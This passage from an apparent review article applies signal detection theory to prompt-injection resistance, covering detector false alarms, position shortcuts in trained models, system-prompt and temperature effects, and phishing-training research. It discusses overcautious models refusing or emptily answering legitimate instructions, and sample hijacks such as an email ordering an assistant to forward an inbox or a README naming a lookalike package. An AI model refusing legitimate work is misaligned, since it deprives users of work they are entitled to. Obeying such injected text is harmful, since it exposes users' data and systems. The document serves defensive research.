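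The removal test is more informative because it compares versions of the same texts. For ProtectAIv2, removing the trigger words eliminates 30 points of the 40-point rise. For LakeraGuard, it eliminates only 11 of 49, so most of the rise must come from other differences between NotInject and ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues also report that inserting a random technical term instead of a trigger word did not raise refusals in the same way, but they give no figures.

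The 58.5% rate for LakeraGuard also conflicts with an earlier result. In the InjecGuard tests, LakeraGuard raised 42 false alarms across all 339 NotInject texts, whereas a 58.5% rate means 66 false alarms on just a third of them. LakeraGuard is a commercial product, so it may have changed between the two tests.

Li and colleagues conclude that trained models do worse on unfamiliar subjects, but they didn't test this separately. The accuracy figures they give are averages from the two-question experiment, where position could have caused the drop. First and second questions also came from the same subjects, so topic can't explain the difference between them. Two of the reported figures are wrong. The SecAlign version of Llama fell from 31.6% to 22.4%, a drop of 9.2 points rather than the reported 3.1, and the StruQ version's average should be 16.2% instead of 12.8%.

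Of the three biases, position bias is well supported for trained models. Trigger words clearly affect some detectors, but the evidence that they have a large effect on trained models is weak.

Shire and Kim properly tested how topic affects a detector's false alarms. Their simple word-frequency detector flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts and 1.2% of harmless financial texts, but 25.2% of harmless texts from European Court of Human Rights cases. It caught at least 97% of the attacks in each field, rounded to the nearest point. A tester who used only medical and financial texts would have missed the high false-alarm rate on legal texts.

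### Why training rewards a shortcut

Whenever a StruQ or SecAlign training example contains two instructions, the second is an attack. A model can therefore produce the right output on every example either by following only the instructions in the trusted section, as the developers intended, or by answering the first instruction and skipping any later one. The loss favors neither rule, so the model may learn whichever is easier, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning.

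StruQ's unaltered examples don't prevent the model from learning the shortcut. Each contains only one instruction, so the shortcut and the intended rule both give the right answer. To penalise the shortcut, an example would need a second instruction that the model *should* follow. Adding harmless examples to the training, even in large numbers, may therefore do little if none of them shares the attacks' surface features.

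Li and colleagues attribute the shortcut to training on prompts labelled benign or malicious. StruQ and SecAlign don't use such labels, but the explanation requires only a feature that separates attacks from legitimate cases in the training data.

The best evidence comes from the experiment in the previous section, where Chen and colleagues changed this feature by moving about half of the injections to the start of the data. The model then completed far more office tasks. In one failure before the change, a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. The system message already contained several instructions, so the user's request came last, and the model returned an empty response. The change also raised the GPQA score from 38.9% to 48.0%, so the shortcut had hurt performance outside agent tasks too.

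The model might have learned only to ignore instructions at the start and end of the data. To check, the team hid injections in the middle of 11,000 news articles, a position not used in training. These succeeded 52.9% of the time against the untrained model and never against the trained one. The trained model also did better when asked to rewrite harmless commands without carrying them out, succeeding 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training.

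### How a shortcut changes the measured sensitivity

A shortcut makes d′ depend heavily on how many legitimate test cases share the attacks' surface feature. If s is that share, then

FA = (1 − s) × FA without the feature + s × FA with the feature

The StruQ version of Llama has false-alarm rates of 6% on first questions and 90% on second ones. If it resists 99% of simple attacks, its d′ depends on the mix of questions in the test, even when the model and attacks stay the same. It is 3.88 with only first questions, 2.38 when half the cases are second questions (a false-alarm rate of 48%), and 1.04 with only second questions.

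People often give two instructions in one message, and an agent's most important instruction may well come after a long system message.

### When the model ignores who gave the instruction

Li and colleagues' prompts test whether a model resists harmless instructions. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's response depends on who gave the instruction. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore those limits, either in the user's message, where it had no authority, or in the system message, where it did.

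The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second. Treating these as the hit rate and false-alarm rate gives a d′ of only 0.47. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% and 74% of the time, so the training had raised false alarms without stopping any more attacks. A test that placed the sentence only in the user's message would have missed this, because both models scored nearly perfectly there. However, a system message that sets limits and then cancels them is an odd test case, and a cautious model might reasonably hesitate.

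Shortcuts can also make a model miss attacks. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples with no attacks. In each, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as data or as a new instruction. The model learned to treat the text as data, and its resistance to one set of hijacking attempts rose from 4% to 33%. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers stayed largely the same. It had learned to obey certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, regardless of who asked for them. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to 72%.

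This model still gave priority to whatever came first in the prompt, so a few general sentences placed before the system message's main instruction cut its success rate against a simple attack from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after the main instruction. Changing only the numbers that encode each token's position had a similar effect. The researchers argue that developers who patch one shortcut at a time will keep finding new ones, and that a clearer signal of where each message comes from is a better remedy. They provide this signal by leaving a large gap in the position numbers between the system's tokens and the user's.

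### Do the repairs carry over to other harmless texts?

Newer tests put trigger words in more realistic settings. *CAPTURE* (2025) places NotInject's words in harmless requests from six application areas, and *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to email. Some recent detectors do well on NotInject itself. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the texts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three.

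A low false-alarm rate on NotInject may not carry over to harmless texts from other sources. Shire and Kim compared two sets of harmless prompts about security and the workings of AI models. They wrote 600 to resemble attacks and chose 872 by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions. Their best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts, 31% of the public ones and 48% of the ones they wrote. With a hit rate of about 98.8%, these rates give d′ values of 4.5, 2.7 and 2.3, respectively.

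They then retrained the detector with additional harmless examples that resembled attacks. This almost eliminated the false alarms on the prompts they had written but left most of those on the public prompts, and adding more examples of the same kind did not help. If they had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have looked solved. They did not try adding harmless examples modelled on the public prompts, which might eliminate most of the remaining false alarms.

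## Experiments that change only the prompt or the sampling temperature

Changing only the system prompt leaves the model's weights fixed, so these experiments measure how much instructions alone can change the two error rates. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) examined why safety prompts, system messages that tell a model to avoid harm, make models refuse more harmful requests. The prompts might help a model recognise harm, or the model might already recognise it and the prompts might only make it more likely to refuse.

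### Seventy-two prompts and the same requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote eight families of system prompt and tested them on 13 models. Each family had a different priority: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, isolating untrusted text, giving safe help, or treating supplied text as material to process.

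Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. In the refusing family, a vague prompt told the model to avoid helping with unsafe requests. An explicit prompt told it to refuse requests for harmful, illegal or abusive actions and to give no steps that would enable them. The third level added a fallback, such as asking one question, for doubtful cases. Each model received the same requests under all 72 prompts.

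In the signal detection analysis, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Ten open models received 600 harmful and 250 safe requests from the public test sets HarmBench and XSTest. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost.

### How much the prompts moved each measure

Every model refused more readily under the refusing prompts than under the answering prompts. The average criterion c was 0.302 for the refusing prompts and 0.553 for the answering prompts. Sensitivity (d′) ranged from 2.25 with the evidence prompts to 2.46 with the answering prompts. But most of the other differences between prompt families were not statistically significant, and their direction varied by model.

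Gupta and Tanwisuth summarise these effects with partial eta squared. For prompt family, this is the share of variation that family explains after removing the variation that model and clarity explain. Across all 312 combinations of model, family and clarity, it was 0.286 for c and only 0.080 for d′.

These figures exaggerate the difference because they compare squared variation. Moving from the answering to the refusing prompts shifts both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, while a difference of 0.21 in d′ shifts each by about 0.1, in opposite directions. The prompts' largest effect on the threshold was therefore a little over twice their largest reported effect on recognition. That still supports the main conclusion, but the effect on recognition isn't negligible.

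The results for clarity are more one-sided. The last two columns of the table give the rates for a model with the average c and d′ at each level.

| Clarity | c | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with a fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 | 80% | 5.8% |

Clarity had a partial eta squared of 0.188 for c and 0.014 for d′. The rise in d′ from 2.36 to 2.41 was not significant, but this doesn't rule out an effect on recognition. Judging from the published statistics, the uncertainty in the rise is about 0.06 either way, so a real gain of 0.1 is possible.

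In several families, the clearer prompts also mention refusal more often than the vague ones. In the answering family, for example, the vague prompts only ask the model to be helpful, while one of the fallback versions tells it to refuse clearly harmful requests. Part of the fall in c may therefore come from telling the model to refuse, rather than from stating the same instruction more clearly.

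The choice of model (partial eta squared of 0.914) affected d′ far more than the prompt did. Among the ten open models, average d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. A system prompt is unlikely to fix a model that often confuses harmful and safe requests.

### Limits of the experiment

The signal detection analysis covers harmful requests, not hijacks. Whether an instruction is a hijack depends on who gave it, so a prompt that explains which sources have authority might improve recognition of hijacks more than a prompt about harm improves recognition of harmful requests.

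The frontier models' results are very imprecise. A matched comparison of all 13 models used only 20 safe and 8 harmful requests, so one harmful request accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the hit rate. The main result doesn't depend on these models, though. In the ten open models alone, prompt family had a larger effect on c (partial eta squared 0.360) than on d′ (0.063).

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses without seeing the requests. When one person checked 105 responses from the frontier models, the automated labels matched the person's 69% of the time. They matched for 18 of the 21 responses that the person called refusals, the category that matters most for c and d′. Safe help means declining the harmful part of a request and offering something useful instead. The labels matched in only 5 of 27 cases of safe help.

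Gupta and Tanwisuth also count both clarification and safe help as non-refusals, so answering a harmful request with a question counts as a miss, even though it does no harm. This could matter a great deal, because the judge labelled about a third of all responses as clarification, and nearly half of those under the clarifying prompts. A prompt that replaced refusals of harmful requests with questions would lower the measured d′ without making the model any worse at recognising harm. Any needless questions it caused about safe requests would also go unmeasured, because they don't count as false alarms.

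The averages can hide effects on individual models. If a prompt improved recognition in one model and reduced it in another, the two changes would largely cancel out. A developer who wants to know how a prompt affects a particular model has to test that model.

### Prompts about hierarchy and untrusted text

Two of the prompt families are directly relevant to hijacking. The hierarchy prompts tell the model that higher-ranking instructions prevail, and the source-isolation prompts tell it to treat quoted text, web pages, emails and tool outputs as data. To see their effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth also used 2,520 items from IHEval, a test of the instruction hierarchy that includes both conflicting and compatible instructions.

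Under the hierarchy prompts, the share of responses that openly put a higher-ranking instruction first rose from 1.3% to 9.1%. Under the source-isolation prompts, the share that openly treated outside text as data rose from 0.2% to 1.0%. These increases show little about resistance to hijacking, because the judge could assign these labels only if the response mentioned priority or sources. If an assistant summarised Bob's email and silently ignored his order to forward the inbox, the judge would probably record ordinary compliance. An assistant could also say that it treats emails as data and still forward the inbox.

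The labels were also unreliable. The person who checked the responses found four cases of source isolation, but the automated label didn't match in any of them, and a later review found that none met the definition. Gupta and Tanwisuth don't report the rate of hits on the conflicting IHEval cases or false alarms on the compatible ones, though a judge that saw the original instructions could measure both using the same items.

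*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) gives some evidence that prompts can do more than make agents more cautious. It tested two simple defences, repeating the user's request and putting markers around outside text. Without an attack, both raised the completion of user tasks by 10–13% for gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it by 3–7% for Qwen3-32B. Greater caution alone should not help an agent complete harmless tasks. Repeating the request may remind the model what to do, and markers show it where the outside text begins and ends.

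### When firmer prompts don't behave like a threshold

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that safety prompts improved how often models that read images refused harmful requests, but only slightly and inconsistently. The prompts also made the models refuse more harmless requests. In the worst case, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of harmless questions about images.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so by Bayes' theorem a model's odds for each text should change by the same factor. The stated percentage mainly moved the criterion, in the cases where the criterion could move. Models without assistant training changed their odds by too little, and most of those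 with it changed them by too much. The size of the shift also depended on the prompt's wording. Telling an email assistant that attacks are rare may therefore move its threshold in the right direction, but a developer can't assume it will move by the right amount.

### Does temperature act as a threshold?

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The model gives every candidate token a score, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token almost certain to be chosen, while a high one makes the others more likely.

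A simple case suggests that changing the temperature should not work like moving a threshold for refusals. Suppose a refusal depends on a single choice between two opening words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the refusing word with a probability of 80% for each attack and 10% for each legitimate case. Halving the temperature squares the odds of refusal, and doubling it takes their square root.

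| Temperature | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.2% | 3.82 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 67% | 25% | 1.11 | 0.12 |

A higher temperature lowers the hit rate and raises the false-alarm rate, because the extra randomness makes both kinds of decision less consistent. Lowering the temperature wouldn't always help this much, because real responses involve many tokens and a lower temperature also makes a model's mistakes more consistent. Still, testers should use the same temperature before and after training.

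*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the rate at which refusal decisions flipped rose from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1. The paper recommends running each prompt at least three times.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, directly tested whether temperature acts only as a threshold, but used factual questions rather than refusals. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which measures how likely the wording was under the model. If temperature were only a threshold, changing it would shift the criterion c but not change the area under the ROC curve.

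Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 increased both c and the area, which rose by 0.07 to 0.15 depending on the model and question set. The larger area means that log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones better, not that the models knew more. One model's area rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while its share of correct answers on a set of trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli explains that temperature changes the answer itself, whereas a listener who becomes more willing to report a tone still hears the same tone.

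The same study measured the slopes of the models' ROC curves on z axes. The earlier theory could only assume these slopes for language models. They ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the evidence for correct answers was about 1.2 to 1.9 times as variable as the evidence for incorrect ones. This suggests that formulas that assume equal variance can give misleading results for language models too.

These slopes changed when Cacioli reanalysed the same answers in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which added a fourth model and corrected a scoring program that had marked many long correct answers as wrong. The slopes on the trivia questions now ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. Most of the change probably came from grouping the confidence scores differently, since the new grouping gave slopes of 0.81 to 1.18 even with the old scoring. For three of the four models, the new measure of how well confidence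 tracked correctness barely changed across temperatures from 0.3 to 1. Because the slope depends on the model and the method, neither 0.52 nor 0.84 is suitable for a calculation about hijacking.

### Can models predict their own refusals?

A tester could draw a whole curve with little effort if a model could report how close it was to refusing. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request and how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 5, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Here the signal is an actual refusal, and a hit is a refusal that the model predicted.

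| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | Accuracy at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 76.3% |

Llama had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 but was less accurate, because it predicted far too many refusals. Its figures aren't quite consistent. Its d′ and c imply that it wrongly predicted a refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, but its 68.7% accuracy on requests it almost always answered implies a rate of about 31%.

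The predictions were worst on borderline requests, where a tester would need them most. For GPT-5.2, d′ fell from 1.78 on requests that it consistently answered to 0.51 on those that it refused 20–40% of the time. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a model can't reliably predict a decision that varies with small changes in wording. But GPT-5.2 also reported little doubt, giving the highest confidence rating to 87% of its predictions, including 80% of its errors. Because so many of the ratings are the same, they add few useful points to a ROC curve.

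Gondil also concludes that truly ambiguous requests are rare, since almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The design largely guarantees this result, because a request tested in three wordings can normally have a refusal rate of only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Finding requests near a model's threshold would require running each request many more times.

### Firmer instructions as a baseline for training

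These experiments suggest a way to judge hijack-resistance training that takes little compute, although none of them tested it on hijacks. If stricter instructions mostly raise a model's hit and false-alarm rates together, a developer can run the untrained model with several system prompts, from permissive to strict, and plot the two rates. Training has improved recognition only if the trained model has a higher hit rate than the untrained model does when a stricter prompt gives it the same false-alarm rate.

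In the earlier worked example, a lower threshold alone raised hits from 80% to 95% and false alarms from 2% to 10.6%. If a stricter prompt has the same effect, training that produces those rates is no better than adding a few sentences to the system message.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show that some training only moves the threshold. They asked models whether using a tool would improve a situation, such as whether a humidifier would help in a very dry room. They shifted a model's internal activations to make it say yes more often, then trained an unshifted copy to imitate the shifted model. In the four models they tried, this moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity, and accuracy rose by one to five points. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity and improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

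The greater readiness to act carried over to all six outside benchmarks, but the improved sensitivity did not do so consistently. If hijack-resistance training behaves the same way, it might make a model more likely to treat any input as an attack, but better at detecting attacks only in cases like those in its training. A prompt-only baseline would then be most useful on cases unlike those in training.

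The prompts may cover too narrow a range of c. If the effects of family and clarity are additive, Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts move c on average from about 0.62 (vague answering prompts) to 0.23 (refusing prompts with a fallback). Raising hits from 80% to 95%, as in the example, requires a shift of 0.81, about twice as much. A developer would need stronger wording than theirs or have to guess how the curve continues beyond their data.

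Prompts can also reduce recognition. In a small exploratory test, Cacioli gave two models a cautious system prompt, which barely changed c but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The test concerned confidence in factual answers, so the result may not apply to refusals. But if strict prompts also lower sensitivity there, the curve they produce will be too low and training will look better than it is. Trying several wordings of each prompt reduces this risk.

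The opposite problem arises if a prompt improves recognition, which it might do by explaining which sources to trust. The points would then no longer lie on a single curve, so the developer couldn't use them to estimate its slope. They would still be a fair baseline, because a training run that does worse than a better-written prompt isn't worth its cost.

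## Studies of people trained to spot phishing and false news

Employers train their staff to recognise phishing, which is email that impersonates a trusted sender to get a password, a payment or a click. Researchers have also built games that teach people to spot false news. Both kinds of training can make people distrust everything, as hijack-resistance training can do to a language model. Psychologists have tested for this with d′, c and ROC curves, and they found mistakes in earlier studies, some of which are easy to repeat with language models.

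### Judging an email and acting on it

Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, asked people to decide whether an email was phishing in one task and what to do with it in another. The researchers measured sensitivity and response bias in both tasks. Their first experiment varied the order of the tasks and whether participants knew how common phishing was in the test. Their second varied which task participants did.

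Participants performed differently when judging messages than when deciding how to act on them, but the other changes to the task had no clear effect. Although participants were cautious, they recognised phishing too poorly for their caution to protect them. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues later gave the task to members of a long-running study of people's computer habits, who detected phishing about as well as the earlier participants.

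A test of judgement can't stand in for a test of behaviour, because someone may believe an email is genuine and still delete it because it looks dull, or suspect it and click anyway. Language models show a similar gap. SecAlign, for example, ignored attacks that it failed to flag. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018) also measured judgement and behaviour separately, using 40 emails, some phishing and some genuine. Participants said how malicious each email seemed and whether they would keep it, delete it or seek more information.

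Canfield et al. found that people who expected worse consequences from their actions were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. This is the right direction under the cost rule, but the correlation doesn't show that the expected consequences caused the caution. Confident people were better at telling phishing from genuine email, but they were also more willing to treat any email as legitimate.

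Neither experiment trained anyone, but Canfield discussed training in *Gone phishin'* (2016), a press release from Carnegie Mellon University. In embedded training, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and teaches those who fall for them. Canfield suspected that this mostly makes people more cautious, and thought that caution might be more useful than better recognition of phishing. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (2018), Canfield and Fischhoff similarly found in a cost–benefit analysis that changing response bias had a greater net benefit than raising sensitivity.

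Training that only moves employees' threshold for suspicion can still be worthwhile, because giving away a password may harm the company far more than deleting a genuine newsletter. But an employer that mistakes this added caution for better recognition of phishing will underestimate how much genuine email its staff now ignore.

### Games against false news

Bad News is a browser game in which the player builds a following by spreading fake news. People have played it over a million times. It takes about 15 minutes and teaches six misinformation techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Its designers call the approach inoculation, because a weak dose of misinformation is meant to help people resist misinformation they meet later. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19.

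In the early studies, people rated headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing a game. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) compared 96 people who played Bad News with 102 who played Tetris. Ratings of fake headlines fell further in the Bad News group, which the paper presented as clear evidence that the game worked. Participants also rated three true headlines, but the paper didn't analyse those ratings.

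Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five papers on the two games. The data covered 17,867 people in eight groups that played one of the games and five comparison groups that played Tetris or nothing. The seven-point ratings gave six points on each ROC curve. The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve and response bias by a score called B″D. If a hit is rejecting a fake headline and a false alarm is rejecting a true one, the score is

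B″D = [H × FA − (1 − H)(1 − FA)] / [H × FA + (1 − H)(1 − FA)]

It runs from −1 for someone who believes everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything, so it rises with suspicion, unlike c. The table shows averages before and after for some of the groups.

| Group | People | Area under the curve | B″D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first study | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, compared with Tetris | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
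| Tetris, same study | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News, more ambiguous headlines | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| Bad News, clearer headlines | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| Bad News, average of four tests over 13 weeks | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| Go Viral!, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

The first study of Bad News seems to show better discrimination, but it used only two true headlines, about Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's departure from the EU. Players rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and even strong general suspicion was unlikely to make them doubt such familiar facts. The fake headlines, which the researchers invented, were more ambiguous. In the other Bad News studies in the table, the area under the curve did not change significantly.

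Across all the groups, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suspicion rose by 0.57 standard deviations with the games and 0.16 without them, which was a significant difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more sceptical of all news without helping them tell true from false. These data support the claim about scepticism well. The claim about discrimination is less certain, because the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way on the 0.08 difference, so a modest benefit is still possible.

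Their reanalysis also explains why the original studies looked encouraging. Belief in fake headlines often fell more than belief in true ones. Because ROC curves are bowed, a change of threshold alone can produce this pattern, as it did in the earlier worked example, but the pattern is easy to read as better discrimination.

### Why suspicion might rise

A change in B″D could mean either that people raised their threshold, demanding more evidence before believing a headline, or that their threshold stayed the same while every headline, true or false, began to look less trustworthy. Both produce the same hit and false-alarm rates, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could not tell which had happened.

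The second explanation is plausible because respectable newspapers also use emotional language and publish polarised coverage, which are among the features that the games teach people to distrust. A player who learns to notice these features will find them in both true and false headlines, much as some detectors flag harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks.

The tests themselves may have added to the suspicion. In most of the Bad News studies, people saw far more fake headlines than true ones, so they could have learned during the first test that "fake" was usually the right answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because suspicion also rose in the Go Viral! studies, which used equal numbers of each.

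Extra suspicion is harder to justify with news than with phishing. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people are already better at rating false news as false than true news as true. Most of the news people encounter is also true, so even a small rise in false alarms means they doubt many true headlines.

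### Replies from the games' side

One response was to improve the training. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on the original game studies, added an exercise after the game. Players rated real and fake headlines and learned whether they had been right. Across the experiments run inside the games, the exercise made players better at telling real news from fake, mainly by helping them recognise *real* news.

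*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists the signal detection results for one of these experiments, which had 2,558 participants. Bad News alone raised suspicion by 0.35 standard deviations and did not significantly change discrimination, as the critics would have predicted. When people also did the exercise, suspicion rose by only 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06, a tiny but statistically significant gain. Leder and colleagues couldn't assign people to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, practice on both kinds of headline seems to have limited the side effect. Guo and colleagues' training includes tasks in which refusing counts as failure, and these do much the same for a language model.

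The other response was a larger analysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias, which contradicts both of the critics' conclusions. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all the data came from one research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't remove it.

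Evidence from outside the group is less favourable. Four teams repeated the comparison of Bad News with Tetris using more true tweets, and Bad News reduced belief in true tweets about as much as belief in false ones. *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) tested Bad News with a larger set of headlines taken from the internet, and the game changed neither discrimination nor suspicion.

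Seabrooke and colleagues then followed up the most favourable result in their list, an Indian study of 1,002 people which found that the game Bad News improved discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either, so easier headlines may not explain the earlier result. The new study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but could have missed one of 0.1.

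The dispute isn't settled. The pooled analysis is large enough to make a small average gain in recognition plausible, but the independent studies suggest that the gain depends heavily on which headlines are used and on whether players practise with real news as well as fake.

### Rare attacks are easier to miss

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, studied how the frequency of attacks affects people's ability to catch them. Participants did simulated office work that involved 300 emails, some with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group.

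Rarer attacks can still do less harm in total. Someone in the 1% group received three attacks, so they could miss at most three, while someone in the 20% group who missed just a tenth of theirs would miss six.

Some of the extra misses may also be a sensible response to attacks being rare. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, an ideal reader with a d′ of 2 should catch about 62% of attacks when they make up 20% of emails, but only about 10% when they make up 1%. People may also stop paying attention, which would lower their sensitivity. Reminding people how harmful a miss is might correct their threshold for flagging an email but do little for a tired reader. The results of Canfield et al. suggest that telling people the base rate may not change much.

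Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in teams of people and machines. As automatic filters remove more attacks, the person checking what gets through becomes worse at catching the ones that remain. An assistant that blocks obvious hijacks and asks its user to approve doubtful actions puts that user in the same position. In the earlier example of such a policy, attacks made up less than 0.1% of the questions, well below the lowest rate in this experiment. A developer who assumes that users will answer correctly should test them with attacks at a realistic rate.

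### What applies to language models

The lessons about measurement apply almost unchanged to hijack-resistance training. Gains measured only on attacks are no more trustworthy than gains measured only on fake headlines, and adding legitimate cases doesn't help if they are as obvious as the headlines about the border wall and Brexit. A model could become far more suspicious and still comply with a plain request to confirm a meeting at 10am, so a test built from such requests would miss the change. The legitimate cases need to be about as ambiguous as the attacks.

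*Many phish in the 𝒞* criticises signal detection studies of phishing for assuming that each person always decides in the same way, when people sometimes deliberate and sometimes react to an emotional appeal. The model in the earlier example, which has different thresholds for email and code, also violates this assumption.

The effects of fatigue and motivation in these studies don't apply to models. People tire over 300 emails and care more about some tests than others, but a model with fixed weights treats the 300th email, in a fresh conversation, as it would have treated the first. It also can't learn from its inbox that attacks are rare unless its developer trains it on that inbox or earlier emails remain in the prompt. People may remember headlines they have already rated, so researchers must either repeat items or find a second set of equal difficulty. A developer can give a model the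 same cases before and after training, as long as those cases stay out of the training data.

The size of the effects in people is also a poor guide to how well hijack-resistance training can work. In the comparison with Tetris, the change in area among Bad News players corresponds to a rise in d′ of only about 0.1, if the distributions are normal and equally wide. Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5-Mini's d′ by nearly 1.2 on their own tests. Playing a game for 15 minutes is a much weaker intervention than changing a model's weights with thousands of graded examples, so the game's failure to improve people's recognition is little reason to expect hijack-resistance training to fail to improve a model's.

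## How to test whether a training run improved recognition

After a training run, a developer needs to know whether the new version of a model recognises attacks better or just resists more of everything. The developer can check this by running the old and new versions on the same cases, following the steps below. Researchers have published most of these steps separately, some for other tasks. Combining them into one test is a proposal, not established practice.

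| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Pair each attack with a legitimate case that differs only in authority or intent | Published in part: Bolliger and Jäger matched conflicts with compatible prompts |
| Keep whole families of attacks and legitimate cases out of training | Published for other tasks: Dong and colleagues |
| Record refusing, ignoring, asking and obeying separately | Adapted from the six codes of Gupta and Tanwisuth |
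| Run both versions on the same items | Published: Laubrock, Dong and colleagues |
| Run each version under several system prompts | Published, but not for comparing models before and after training: Gupta and Tanwisuth |
| Compare hit rates at equal false-alarm rates | Published for detectors; a proposal for trained models |
| Repeat with attackers who adapt to each version | Published for attacks; a proposal for false alarms |

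### Matched pairs

The two cases in a matched pair share as much wording as possible and request the same action. They differ only in who has authority or in what the instruction would do. To vary authority, the tester can use Bob's email requesting the March invoices in both cases. The user has asked only for a summary in the attack, but in the legitimate case has told the assistant to send Bob any invoices he asks for. To vary intent, the tester can write two README files with instructions for a coding agent to install a package, naming the project's own package in one file and an attacker's lookalike in the other.

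Dong and colleagues built their questions about tools in a similar way. Each tool appears in one situation where it helps and another where it does harm, such as a humidifier in a dangerously wet room. They also trained a simple classifier on the wording of the questions, and it did no better than chance on situations with unfamiliar tools. A developer should run the same check on hijacking pairs, because if word counts alone can separate the attacks from their twins, the model can use the same shortcut.

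Every prompt must contain enough information to determine the right answer. Emails with claims that the assistant can't check, such as the forged travel approval, belong in a separate set.

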